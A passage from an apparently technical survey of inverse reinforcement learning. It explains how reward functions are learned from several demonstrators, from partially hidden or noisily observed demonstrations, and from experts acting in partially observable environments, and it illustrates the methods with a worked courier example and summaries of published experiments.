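Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a different portal and acted as though the others did not exist. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the reward learned by the new method fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a version of maximum entropy IRL, the loss barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. In another experiment, each demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last. The loss then fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL. The design suits the new method, because a demonstrator who doesn't know about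 a portal makes the same mistake every time, and a Boltzmann model treats a consistent mistake as a preference.

A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would achieve.

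All of this depends on the declared limits, which can exclude the true reward if set too low and exclude almost nothing if set too high. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which they acknowledge is a heuristic. Using the intersection also means assuming that all the demonstrators pursue the same reward.

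## Demonstrations that are partly hidden or noisily observed

So far, the learner has had a complete and correct record of the courier's trips. An imperfect camera affects only the learner's evidence, since the courier still knows exactly where they are and chooses as before. Occlusion completely hides some steps of a demonstration. A noisy sensor returns a reading at every step, but the reading may be wrong. An observation model can describe both faults because it gives the probability of each reading, including no reading, for each true state and action.

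Suppose the learner's camera records 50 per cent of the trips through the dry corridor and 90 per cent of those through the wet one. Of the courier's 80 dry and 20 wet trips, it records 40 and 18. For the other 42, the learner knows only that the courier reached the door. Dropping these trips leaves 40 dry trips out of 58, or 69 per cent, and gives a value difference of ln(40/18), or 0.80, when the true difference is ln(80/20), or 1.39. More data would not correct this, because the dry share of recorded trips would stay at about 69 per cent. Dropping the unseen trips is harmless only if the camera misses the same share of trips in both corridors.

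### Matching only the visible states

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi studied occlusion from 2014 onwards with robots that watch other robots from a fixed vantage point. The learner sees everything inside a known area and nothing outside it. Standard maximum entropy IRL compares the policy's feature expectations with the expert's, but here the expert's recorded totals omit everything that happened out of view. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes the first remedy, IRL*, in which the learner computes how much of each feature its candidate policy would produce in the visible states alone and matches that to the record.

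This works for the courier if a camera covers all of the wet corridor and none of the dry one. The camera records 20 wet trips and the learner knows there were 100 trips, so only a policy that takes the wet corridor 20 per cent of the time fits. The inferred difference is 1.39, which is correct.

The method cannot infer preferences among hidden options. If a third corridor, noisy but dry, is also out of view, nothing constrains the weights on length and noise. Maximum entropy then assigns 40 of the 80 hidden trips to each of the two unseen corridors, whatever the courier prefers. IRL* also does not suit the camera with catch rates of 50 and 90 per cent, because neither corridor is always visible or always hidden.

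### Filling in the hidden steps

HiddenDataEM, which Bogert, Lin, Doshi and Kulić published in 2016, estimates what happened out of view. It rests on the principle of latent maximum entropy, which Wang and colleagues had developed for statistical models with hidden variables. Each trajectory X consists of a visible part Y and a hidden part Z. The learner replaces the expert's incomplete feature totals with an average over all the ways of completing each trajectory:

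φ̂_k = (1/n) Σ_Y Σ_Z P(Z|Y;θ) f_k(Y,Z)

Here n is the number of trajectories and f_k(Y,Z) is the total of feature k along the completed trajectory. The probability of a completion depends on the expert's policy and on the dynamics, which the learner has to know or estimate separately. Suppose a guard leaves the camera's view at one end of a hallway and reappears at the other end ten seconds later. Only a few hidden routes connect the two sightings, and the learner weights each by its probability.

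The calculation is circular, because the learner needs the reward weights θ to complete the data and the completed data to find the weights. Expectation-maximization (EM) handles this by alternating between two steps. The E step computes φ̂ with the current weights. The M step holds φ̂ fixed and solves the ordinary maximum entropy problem for new weights. The steps repeat until the weights stop changing.

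This does not improve the estimate for the courier. Every unseen trip starts at the junction and ends at the door, so the visible steps contain no information about which corridor the courier took. If the search starts at 50 per cent, it counts half of the 42 unseen trips as dry, which gives 61 dry trips out of 100. The next round counts 61 per cent of them as dry, which gives 65.6. The estimates converge to 69 per cent, the same figure as dropping the unseen trips altogether. But the dry corridor takes longer to walk, so recording arrival times with a clock at the door would identify the corridor on each unseen trip and bring the total back to 80.

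The learner could also use the fact that it did not see the courier, since this camera misses dry trips five times as often as wet ones. HiddenDataEM cannot use this evidence. It requires perfect knowledge of the visible steps and cannot use partial information about the others, as Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022) point out in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*.

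### Using sensor readings as evidence

Kitani and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL with partial observations in 2012, calling it hidden-variable inverse optimal control. Their method adds the likelihood of the sensor readings as a feature. Bogert and colleagues object that the results can be wrong because the method does not use the learned policy to improve the estimate of where the agent was.

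The courier example shows how large this error can be. An unseen trip has probability 0.5 in the dry corridor and 0.1 in the wet one. A learner that ignores the courier's habits would count five sixths of the 42 unseen trips, or 35, as dry. The total is then 75 per cent, and the value difference is 1.10. But the courier's evident preference for the dry corridor makes it more probable still that an unseen trip was dry. If p is the current estimate of the dry share, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an unseen trip was dry as

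0.5p / (0.5p + 0.1(1 − p))

EM applies this formula repeatedly. Starting from p = 0.5, the first round gives 75 per cent. At p = 0.75 the formula gives 0.9375, which adds 39.4 trips to the 40 that the camera recorded and raises the estimate to 79.4 per cent. The estimate converges to 80 per cent, with a difference of 1.39. This correctly implies that 40 of the unseen trips were dry and two were wet.

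Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, used EM in this way for a robot that listens to a patroller it mostly cannot see. The loudness of the patroller's movement falls with the square of its distance, which helps the robot locate it. To also infer the patroller's action, the robot needs to know whether the sound is getting louder or quieter. It can't tell this from a single reading per step, and comparing that reading with the previous one would break the assumption that each reading depends only on the present state and action. Shahryari and Doshi therefore treat the sound during a step as one observation, a curve of the form k/(at² + bt + c), which the robot fits to whatever samples it has. The robot needs no record of the patroller's actions, because EM treats both the states and the actions as hidden.

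The baseline picks the most probable state and action for each step from the sensor reading alone, then runs ordinary IRL on the result. In a simulated corridor guarded by a drone, EM had lower inverse learning error than the baseline as the noise increased. In a physical test, a small wheeled robot had 30 minutes to learn another robot's patrol and reach a goal without being seen. It succeeded in seven of ten runs with EM, four with the baseline, and one when it set off at a random time. Ten runs per method are too few to establish that EM beats the baseline, but EM's advantage over a random start is unlikely to be due to chance.

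### The principle of uncertain maximum entropy

Shahryari and Doshi maximize the entropy of a joint distribution over trajectories and sensor readings. Bogert and colleagues find the result hard to interpret, because the joint distribution takes the exponential form that IRL normally gives to trajectories alone. The readings belong to the learner's equipment and have nothing to do with the expert's reward. Their own principle, uncertain maximum entropy, leaves the readings out of the model and uses them only in the constraint. For every feature k,

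Σ_X P(X) φ_k(X) = Σ_ω P̃(ω) Σ_X P(X|ω) φ_k(X)

In this equation X is a trajectory, φ_k(X) is the total of feature k along it, ω is a record of readings, and P̃(ω) is the share of demonstrations that produced that record. The left side is the model's feature expectation. The right side is the learner's best estimate of the expert's, given the readings. By Bayes' theorem,

P(X|ω) = P(ω|X) P(X) / P(ω)

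where P(ω|X) is the observation model. If every record identifies its trajectory with certainty, the constraint reduces to that of ordinary maximum entropy IRL. If the readings show some parts of the trajectory perfectly and the rest not at all, it reduces to latent maximum entropy.

With unlimited data, P̃(ω) equals the true P(ω), which cancels. The right side becomes Σ_X P(X) φ_k(X) multiplied by Σ_ω P(ω|X), and the second sum is 1, so the true distribution satisfies the constraint. If each reading is replaced with its most probable cause, the true distribution may not satisfy the constraint. In the courier's case, this replacement would count all 42 unseen trips as dry, which gives 82 per cent and a difference of 1.52, and more trips would not correct the error.

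Bogert and colleagues confirmed this on randomly generated maximum entropy problems, with 1,100 runs for each number of observations. As the number of observations grew, the distribution learned with the new principle approached the true one until it was as close as with infinite data. With the most probable causes, the error levelled off at a higher value.

The cancellation does not prove that only the true distribution fits. If the camera is off, P(X|ω) equals P(X), and every policy satisfies the constraint. EM then returns the share of dry trips it started with.

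To test the method in IRL, Bogert and colleagues simulated a fugitive with a hidden tracking device. The task is to infer which of two safe houses the fugitive is heading for from the pings received by a radio tower. The map has 11 cells, and each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Each reading is either a cell or a record that no ping arrived. The cell given is less reliable when the fugitive is further from the tower, and mountains block many pings from behind them. As with the courier's camera, a missing ping is itself a clue to the fugitive's location.

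Bogert and colleagues compared uncertain maximum entropy with three alternatives, over 800 trials at low noise and 160 at high noise. The first recorded the most probable cell for each reading, so it placed the fugitive at the wrong safe house whenever a ping was missing. They call this an unrealistic worst case. The second dropped the missing pings, and the third filled them in with HiddenDataEM. At low noise, more trajectories did not reduce the first alternative's inverse learning error, and the second stopped improving after very few. HiddenDataEM improved for longer but levelled off at a relatively high error. At high noise, none of the three improved much after the first few trajectories. Only uncertain maximum entropy learned accurately at both noise levels. Every method had the correct dynamics, and uncertain maximum entropy also had the exact observation model.

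### Local optima and the cost of the sum

The ordinary maximum entropy problem is convex because its constraints compare the model's feature expectations with fixed numbers. When P(X|ω) or P(Z|Y) enters the constraint, the unknown distribution appears on both sides and the problem is no longer convex. The equation for the optimal P(X) also gains extra terms that prevent a closed-form solution. Latent and uncertain maximum entropy both drop those terms and keep the exponential form as an approximation. Each M step is then an ordinary convex problem, and each round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed data, but EM can stop at a local maximum.

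For example, suppose the learner in the courier's problem instead has only a log of whether the courier came back by the same corridor on each round trip. A courier who picks the dry corridor 80 per cent of the time, independently in each direction, returns by the same corridor on 68 of 100 round trips. A courier who picks it 20 per cent of the time produces the same log. EM's estimate ends at 80 per cent if it starts above 50, and at 20 per cent if it starts below.

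If a camera also records five one-way trips, four dry and one wet, the best estimate is 80 per cent, but a search that starts low still stops at 23 per cent, where the data are about 50 times less probable. According to Arora and colleagues, HiddenDataEM restarts from random weights several times and keeps the solution with the highest entropy. In this example that rule selects the wrong answer, because a split of 23 to 77 is more even than one of 80 to 20. Choosing the solution with the highest likelihood would select the right one.

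The other difficulty is the number of possible trajectories. In a task with 144 states and five actions, there are 720 state–action pairs and about 270 billion ways to fill in four hidden steps, although the dynamics rule out most of them. A forward and a backward pass through the trajectory can compute the sum over these possibilities without listing them, if each reading depends only on the current step. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) reports that the E step of HiddenDataEM still takes a lot of computation when the hidden stretches are long and unbroken.

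Gibbs sampling replaces the exact sum with an average over random completions. It redraws one hidden state or action at a time, with probabilities that depend on the neighbouring steps and the readings. Shahryari and Doshi used it because the full sum was infeasible in realistic problems. Gibbs sampling works badly when the dynamics are deterministic, because changing one step usually makes the trajectory impossible. In that case, Bogert and Doshi redraw all the states and actions of a trajectory together.

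### Summing inside the Bayesian likelihood

Bayesian IRL can handle hidden steps without altering its basic formula, because probability theory already prescribes what to do with an unknown quantity, which is to sum over it. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, apply this to maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which looks for the single most probable reward function. Their method, MMAP-BIRL, maximizes the prior P(R) times the likelihood of the readings. For one demonstration the likelihood is

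Σ_τ P(s₁) Π_t O(o_t|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t;R) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

The sum runs over all sequences τ of states and actions. O is the observation model, π is the Boltzmann policy for the reward R, and T gives the dynamics. Gradient ascent adjusts the reward weights directly, without separate E and M steps. A search forwards and backwards from the visible steps narrows down what the learner might have observed at the hidden ones.

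At an occluded step, MMAP-BIRL also sums over the readings that the sensor might have returned. The probabilities of all possible readings add up to 1, so the step contributes only its dynamics and policy terms, and the fact that it was hidden has no effect on the estimate. Applied to the courier in this form, the method would give 69 per cent under a flat prior. The learner has to include "not seen" among the possible readings, and the likelihood is then proportional to

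p⁴⁰ (1 − p)¹⁸ (0.5p + 0.1(1 − p))⁴²

which has its maximum at p = 0.8. With a flat prior on the difference between the corridors, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.27, compared with 0.25 when the learner sees every trip. If the learner knows the camera's catch rates exactly, then, losing 42 per cent of the trips costs very little precision.

Suresh and Doshi compared MMAP-BIRL with a version of HiddenDataEM that they had extended with the same observation model. Their first test used a 4 × 4 grid in which a drone watches a fugitive who is sometimes hidden by forest. They varied the share of hidden steps from 10 to 40 per cent and, in a separate test without occlusion, the sensor noise from 20 to 45 per cent. Each result is an average over ten batches of ten trajectories. MMAP-BIRL had a much lower inverse learning error, and its error rose more slowly as occlusion or noise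 increased, but HiddenDataEM ran slightly faster.

In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions by watching a person pick them up, inspect them, and put the blemished ones in a bin. The task has 144 states and five actions. The data were 12 trajectories, in which people walking past the camera hid an average of four states per trajectory. Suresh and Doshi estimated that the vision software was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. MMAP-BIRL again had the lower error, and this time it was more than ten times faster.

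The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With MMAP-BIRL, it put 25 onions in the bin, including 23 of the 30 blemished ones. With HiddenDataEM, it put 26 in the bin, including 16 of the 25 blemished ones. The two batches contained different numbers of blemished onions, and each policy had only one trial of 50. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of summing inside the likelihood, because MMAP-BIRL uses a Gaussian prior and a Boltzmann policy, while HiddenDataEM uses maximum entropy. Either difference could account for part of the result.

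Suresh and Doshi criticize EM as slow and prone to local optima. Direct gradient ascent on the likelihood does not remove the local optima, because they are a property of the likelihood itself. In the round-trip example, it would find the same peaks at 23 and 80 per cent. A prior can help by making one of the peaks less probable.

### Learning during the observation

A robot that watches a patrol may have to act before it has finished watching. Running EM again on all the data after each new trajectory takes longer and longer. The online method of Arora and colleagues, an incremental version of HiddenDataEM, divides the work into sessions. Each session starts from the weights of the previous one and fills in only the new trajectories. It then combines the two sets of feature expectations according to the number of trajectories behind each:

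φ̂_combined = (N φ̂_old + n φ̂_new) / (N + n)

The learner can discard the N old trajectories and keep only their feature expectations. This saves time, but the learner does not revise how it filled in the old hidden steps, even if its later weights make those completions look improbable.

Arora and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where two guards patrol a hallway and the learner has to reach a goal without being seen. The guards see three grid cells ahead, and their reward depends on six features. The learner watches from a fixed position where it can see 30 or 70 per cent of the patrol. Given enough data, the online method learned about as well as the version that processes all the data at once, and it was up to four times faster.

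The difference in speed affected the outcome because each run had a time limit. At low visibility, the batch version ran out of time in more than half of the runs. Its success rate never exceeded 40 per cent, while the online version reached the goal unseen in about 65 per cent of runs when it could see the whole patrol. Timeouts cannot explain the whole gap, because the batch version ran out of time in only 10 per cent of runs with full visibility.

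In his doctoral thesis, Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, gives a guarantee for the online method. Let K be the number of features, n the number of trajectories and n_s the number of random samples used to fill in hidden steps. The log-likelihood of the visible data under the learned weights falls short of that under the true weights by at most

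2K(ε + ε_s)/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − 2K exp(−2nε²) − 2K exp(−2n_s ε_s²). The numbers ε and ε_s are the tolerated errors in matching the features and in sampling the hidden steps.

For six features, a discount factor of 0.99 and both errors set to 0.075, about 430 trajectories and as many samples give an 80 per cent probability that the shortfall is at most 180, a limit so large that it excludes very little. The proof also assumes that the features are independent and that the search reaches the required match in each session, which a local optimum can prevent. Even a tight bound of this kind would only limit how poorly the weights explain the data and would not establish that they are close to the true ones.

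### When the observation model is unknown

Recovering the courier's 80 per cent share of dry trips depended on knowing how often the camera misses trips in each corridor. Without the catch rates, the record of 40 dry, 18 wet and 42 unseen trips fits any dry share from 40 to 82 per cent. At 40 per cent, the camera catches every dry trip and 30 per cent of the wet ones. At 82 per cent, it catches every wet trip and about half of the dry ones. The value difference could therefore range from −0.41 to 1.52, so the learner cannot determine which corridor the courier prefers. More trips would not narrow this range, because a change in the assumed catch rates can exactly offset a change in the reward.

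The learner therefore needs outside information about the sensor. Bogert and Doshi first record the expert in a controlled setting where the true states and actions are known. They count how often each reading occurs in each state and use the counts to set a prior, a Dirichlet distribution that assigns probabilities to possible observation models. The learner then updates both the observation model and its estimate of the trajectories as it observes the expert in a less controlled setting. In the courier's building, the controlled recording would involve walking down each corridor several times and counting how often the camera detects the walker.

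Their model also allows for readings that do not come from the expert, such as those caused by a bystander whose shirt is the same colour as the robot's gripper. Every reading has a hidden label for its source, and the vision software supplies a rough probability for each possible source. The learner has to know in advance which objects might cause stray readings. The method uses random sampling to estimate the labels, states and actions together, then passes the feature expectations to HiddenDataEM.

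Bogert and Doshi first tested this in a 5 × 5 grid with 40 readings per step, split equally among the expert and any distracting objects. Assuming that every reading came from the expert worked perfectly with no distracting objects, but the error rose rapidly as they were added. The full model performed nearly as well as IRL on the true trajectories with up to 13 distracting objects, when only about three of the 40 readings came from the expert. In this test, the source probabilities favoured the correct source most of the time.

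The second test simulated a robot arm that sorts onions, with people and other onions in view. A mirror behind the arm gave the learner an indirect view when something blocked the direct one. The full model reached a very low inverse learning error after four trajectories when it had reasonable probabilities for the source of each reading. With equal probabilities for all sources, its error did not fall with more data. Neither did the error of a method that chose the most probable state and action at each step. When Bogert and Doshi removed the distractions, every method reached zero error after two trajectories.

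To avoid needing a controlled recording, Arora's method, RIMEO, uses the confidence scores that a neural network attaches to its classifications. It describes each perceived step by a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished and whether it moved with the hand, and gives each feature a probability of being perceived correctly. If these probabilities are 0.7 for the blemish and 0.9 for the movement, the chance of getting the movement right and the blemish wrong is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. RIMEO chooses the highest-entropy probabilities that agree with the average confidence scores, then runs IRL with the resulting observation model. In simulated onion sorting, it performed better than a neural network method that learns directly from images.

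RIMEO uses the classifier's scores in place of the missing ground truth, so it underestimates the noise when the classifier is confident but wrong. It also assumes that a feature is equally reliable in every state, so it could not represent the courier's camera, which works much better in the wet corridor than in the dry one.

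## Experts who cannot fully see their own situation

Noise in the courier's sensors, unlike noise in the learner's, changes which corridor the courier takes. The learner then has to infer the reward function from choices that depend on the courier's beliefs.

### The belief update and the courier's sensor

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP to agents that cannot see the state directly. It adds a set of sensor readings, an observation model O(z|s′,a) for the agent's own sensors, and an initial belief. A belief b assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and receiving reading z, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' theorem:

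b′(s′) = O(z|s′,a) Σ T(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(z|b,a)

The sum over the previous states s predicts where the action led, O weights that prediction by the probability of the reading, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief summarizes the whole history of actions and readings, so the agent's policy can map each belief to an action.

Suppose the short corridor is wet on 30 per cent of days, and the courier checks it from the junction with a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. The sensor reads "wet" on 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38 per cent, of days. This reading raises the courier's belief that the floor is wet from 30 per cent to 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent. A "dry" reading lowers it to 0.06/0.62, or about 10 per cent. If the courier always follows the sensor, there are four kinds of day:

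| Floor | Reading | Share of days | Belief that the floor is wet | Corridor taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | 24% | 63% | Long |
| Wet | Dry | 6% | 10% | Short |
| Dry | Wet | 14% | 63% | Long |
| Dry | Dry | 56% | 10% | Short |

On 14 per cent of days, the courier takes the long corridor even though the short one is dry. A learner that knows the true state of the floor, and assumes that the courier knows it too, can explain these trips only as mistakes or as a liking for long walks. The courier takes the long corridor on 20 per cent of dry days and 80 per cent of wet days. Under a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1, these rates imply a penalty of ln 4, or 1.39, for the long walk and 2.77 for a wet floor. These penalties reproduce both rates exactly, so the learner cannot detect its error from the record.

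The courier's real costs may be quite different. Let L be the cost of the longer walk and W the cost of a wet floor. Avoiding the short corridor after a "wet" reading makes sense if 0.63W is at least L, and using it after a "dry" reading makes sense if 0.097W is at most L, so following the sensor is optimal whenever W is between 1.6 and 10.3 times L. If a new sign shows whether the floor is wet, the courier stops taking the long corridor on dry days, but the learner still predicts that the courier will take it on 20 per cent of them.

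A courier with W above 10.3L takes the long corridor even after a "dry" reading. The learner sees the courier avoid a dry corridor every time and infers that the courier prefers longer routes.

Uncertainty also gives agents a reason to gather information. In the Tiger problem, a standard test of POMDP methods, an agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after one reading gives an average reward of −6.5. After two readings that agree, the agent is 97 per cent sure, and the average reward for opening the door rises to 6.7. A learner that assumes the agent already knows where the tiger is would have to conclude that the agent finds listening rewarding in itself.

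### Recovering the reward when the learner knows the sensors

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to POMDPs. Their learner is given the full POMDP, including the dynamics and the expert's observation model, but not the reward function. They considered one setting where the learner also has the expert's complete policy and another where it has only demonstrations.

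The complete policy is a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each possible reading leads to a next node. This setting can arise in practice, for example when engineers have written the rules of a spoken dialogue system by hand without specifying a reward function.

The expert is optimal only if no other policy does better at any belief, but there are infinitely many policies and beliefs to check. Choi and Kim therefore compare the expert only with policies that deviate for one step and then return to the controller, and only at a sample of the beliefs that the expert reaches. A deviation can change the action, the node that follows each reading, or both. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards:

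Q(expert's choice at node n and belief b) ≥ Q(deviation at node n and belief b)

The courier's deviations are taking the short corridor after a "wet" reading and taking the long one after a "dry" reading. They give 0.63W ≥ L and 0.097W ≤ L, the same limits as before. In general, these inequalities are necessary for the expert to be optimal but not sufficient, because they omit beliefs outside the sample and larger controllers.

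The number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of readings. In a problem called Heaven/Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to find out which of two places is heaven. The expert's controller has 18 nodes, and there are four actions and 11 readings, which gives 4.6 × 10¹⁵ one-step deviations. Choi and Kim reduce this number with the witness theorem, a result from POMDP planning. If the controller already uses every action, the theorem allows them to change the next node for only one reading at a time. This leaves 3,260 comparisons, and the whole calculation took about six seconds.

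As in Ng and Russell's method, a linear program then picks the reward function with the widest total margin, minus a penalty for too many non-zero rewards. In four problems with 2 to 25 states, the optimal policy for the learned reward was as good as the expert's. In the largest problem, where a rover with 129 possible states decides which rocks to sample, that policy earned 13.4 less than the expert's, which earned about 21.1. The expert's policy was also optimal for the learned reward, so the method had found a feasible reward function, but the wrong one.

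When the learner has only demonstrations, it needs a record of the expert's readings as well as the actions. It reconstructs the expert's beliefs with the update formula and averages each feature over them:

φ(b,a) = Σ b(s) φ(s,a)

The learner can then compare feature expectations as Abbeel and Ng did. With 2,000 trajectories, the two algorithms that work this way matched the expert on the four smaller problems. In the rover problem, they reached 20.1 and 20.4 with 11 well-chosen features, but only 17.8 and 19.1 with 1,024 features, one for each combination of state and action. A third algorithm, which compares the values of policies directly, scored −26.4 with the larger set and took more than eight hours on average. Across these experiments, the algorithms spent 79 per cent of their running time solving POMDPs.

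### Why POMDPs are hard to solve

Most IRL methods have to compute the best policy for each reward function they try. In a POMDP, this means finding the best action for every belief. The optimal value satisfies

V*(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ P(z|b,a) V*(b′) ]

where the second sum runs over the readings z, and b′ is the belief that follows each one. This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, but beliefs vary continuously, so the learner cannot list them in a table as it would the states of a small MDP. Listing histories of actions and readings doesn't help either. The Tiger problem has three actions and two readings, which gives 6²⁰, or more than 10¹⁵, histories after 20 steps. Choi and Kim used an approximate solver that considers only beliefs the agent can reach and represents the policy as a finite-state controller.

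Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, accept a locally optimal policy in exchange for speed. Their learner also knows the whole POMDP except the reward. They use maximum causal entropy instead of a margin, partly because margin methods cannot resolve the ambiguity that suboptimal demonstrations create. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) give this reason in an earlier version of the paper.

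The policy σ(a|z) chooses an action from the current reading. To give it a memory, the method adds the nodes of a finite-state controller to the state. Let μ(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and ν(s,a) the number of those visits on which the agent takes action a. Then

ν(s,a) = μ(s) Σ O(z|s) σ(a|z), summed over the readings z

This equation prevents the policy from using information that the agent lacks. The courier cannot set the probability of taking the short corridor separately for dry and wet floors. On dry days the probability has to be 0.8σ(short|"dry") + 0.2σ(short|"wet"), and on wet days the weights are swapped.

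The problem is nonconvex because it contains the product of two unknowns, μ and σ. The algorithm replaces the product with a linear approximation around the previous policy and solves the resulting linear program. It keeps each action's probability within a fixed factor of its previous value because the approximation is accurate only near the previous policy. It then calculates how often the new policy would actually visit each state. If the objective has improved, it accepts the new policy and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise, it keeps the old policy and tries a smaller change.

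The learner can also use side information about the task. This information is written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula can require a robot to reach a target and return home without ever leaving the road, which is hard to express as a reward for individual states. The algorithm translates the formula into a set of target states and requires the policy to reach them with at least a chosen probability.

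Side information is most useful when the expert can see more than the learner. A courier with perfect sight would take the short corridor on the 70 per cent of days when it is dry, and never get wet shoes. A learner with the 80 per cent sensor cannot match this, because any policy that uses the short corridor will sometimes meet a wet floor. Djeumou and colleagues therefore include the mismatch in the objective instead of requiring an exact match. Side information, such as a rule that the courier must arrive dry on at least 90 per cent of days, would still exclude always taking the short corridor, which keeps the courier dry on only 70 per cent.

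They tested the method on grid games in which the agent sees only its surroundings, and on a simulated wheeled robot. Some experts saw the full state, while others had partial information and a memory of 15 nodes. The method handled POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, compared with tens in most earlier work. Even without side information, it outperformed an adaptation of generative adversarial imitation learning, a neural network method. Side information improved the results further, especially when demonstrations were few.

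### When the learner cannot see the expert's readings

A neuroscientist who watches an animal can record its position and movements but not what it senses. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a method for this situation. They assume the animal is rational, meaning it acts optimally according to its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The parameters θ describe the animal's reward function, the noise in its senses and the dynamics it assumes, which may include mistaken beliefs about what its actions do. The learner knows the true dynamics and the mathematical form of the animal's model, but not θ.

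Kwon and colleagues avoid solving a new POMDP for every guess at θ. Before looking at any behaviour, they train two neural networks on simulated tasks, with a new θ for each episode. One network estimates values and the other chooses actions, and both take the belief and θ as inputs. The trained pair then provides an approximately optimal policy for any θ in the range. To keep the beliefs manageable, an extended Kalman filter describes each one by the mean and spread of a Gaussian.

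To find θ, the learner uses a version of EM that draws random samples of the hidden readings and computes the beliefs they would have produced. It then adjusts θ to increase

Σ [ ln O(o_t|s_t;θ) + ln π(a_t|b_t;θ) ]

summed over time steps and samples. The first term is high when the sampled readings o_t are probable in the true states, and the second is high when the animal's actions are probable given its beliefs.

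Kwon and colleagues tested this on a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A virtual firefly blinks briefly, and the agent has to steer to where it appeared and stop there. The moving ground texture gives the agent a noisy sense of its speed but no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its estimated position and how uncertain that estimate is. The method closely recovered a simulated agent's parameters from 500 trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each. The simulated agent came from the same family of models that the learner searched, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on an animal whose behavior those models don't fit.

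*Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* also uses the expert's choices to learn about a POMDP, but assumes that the expert knows the true model, so their choices provide information about the environment itself. The approach is meant for tasks such as dialogue systems, where the environment is hard to model by hand.

### Testing for optimality without the observation model

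For a single choice like the courier's, the learner can bound the costs without knowing anything about the sensor. Suppose the courier takes the long corridor at several beliefs, and it is the best choice at each. Expected reward is linear in the belief, so the long corridor is also the best choice at the average of those beliefs. If the courier's beliefs are accurate, this average equals the share of long-corridor days on which the floor is wet, which the learner can count.

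In the table above, the floor is wet on 24 of every 38 long-corridor days, or 63 per cent, and on 6 of every 62 short-corridor days, or 10 per cent. These percentages match the courier's beliefs after each reading, so the learner again finds that W is between 1.6 and 10.3 times L, using only the true state of the floor and the corridor taken each day. If the sensor had many readings, each percentage would be an average over several beliefs, and the limits could be wider than those for a learner that saw every reading.

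The same counts can show that the courier is not optimizing. If the floor were wet more often on short-corridor days than on long-corridor days, no positive costs W and L would satisfy both conditions. Most IRL methods assume, without testing, that some reward function explains the behaviour.

Economists call this approach revealed preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to sensing systems, starting with Afriat's theorem, which concerns choices under a budget. Suppose a courier has an hour for deliveries and values every extra delivery. On Monday, a letter takes 10 minutes and a parcel takes 20, and the courier delivers three parcels. On Tuesday the times are reversed, and the courier delivers three letters. Three letters would have fitted into Monday's hour with time to spare, so Monday's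 choice shows a preference for three parcels over three letters. Tuesday's choice shows the opposite preference, so no single utility function can explain both.

Afriat's theorem states that a utility function can explain a finite set of such choices exactly when they contain no contradictory cycle of this kind. An equivalent test asks whether there are numbers φ_k and λ_k > 0, one pair for each observation k, such that

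φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k α_k·(β_s − β_k) for all pairs of observations s and k

Here α_k contains the prices, or the delivery times in the example, and β_k is the choice. Each solution gives a utility function that explains the data, so the learner obtains a set of them. Each function is meaningful only as a ranking of the possible choices, because any increasing transformation of it leads to the same choices.

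The test is a linear program with about N² inequalities and 2N unknowns for N observations, so it doesn't require solving a POMDP. Krishnamurthy's main example is a radar that adapts its signal to a drone. The operator varies the drone's movements, records the radar's responses and tests whether the radar is maximizing some utility function.

Krishnamurthy also extends the approach to agents that act on beliefs. In one version, the learner tests whether an agent maximizes its expected utility while also choosing how accurately to observe. In another, the agent decides at each step whether to keep observing or to stop and act, as in the Tiger problem, and the learner reconstructs the costs of continuing and of stopping.

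## Learning a reward when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the methods above need the transition probabilities, and even the POMDP methods typically require a full model of the environment except for the reward. An observer of a real building, road or hospital ward usually has to estimate these probabilities or do without them.

### Where the transition probabilities enter

The learner needs the dynamics to predict what a candidate reward would lead to. In maximum entropy IRL, the demonstrations supply the expert's feature expectations, but the learner's own depend on where its current policy would lead. Arora and Doshi express this through the state-visitation frequency ψ(s), the number of visits to each state under a policy. In its discounted form it satisfies

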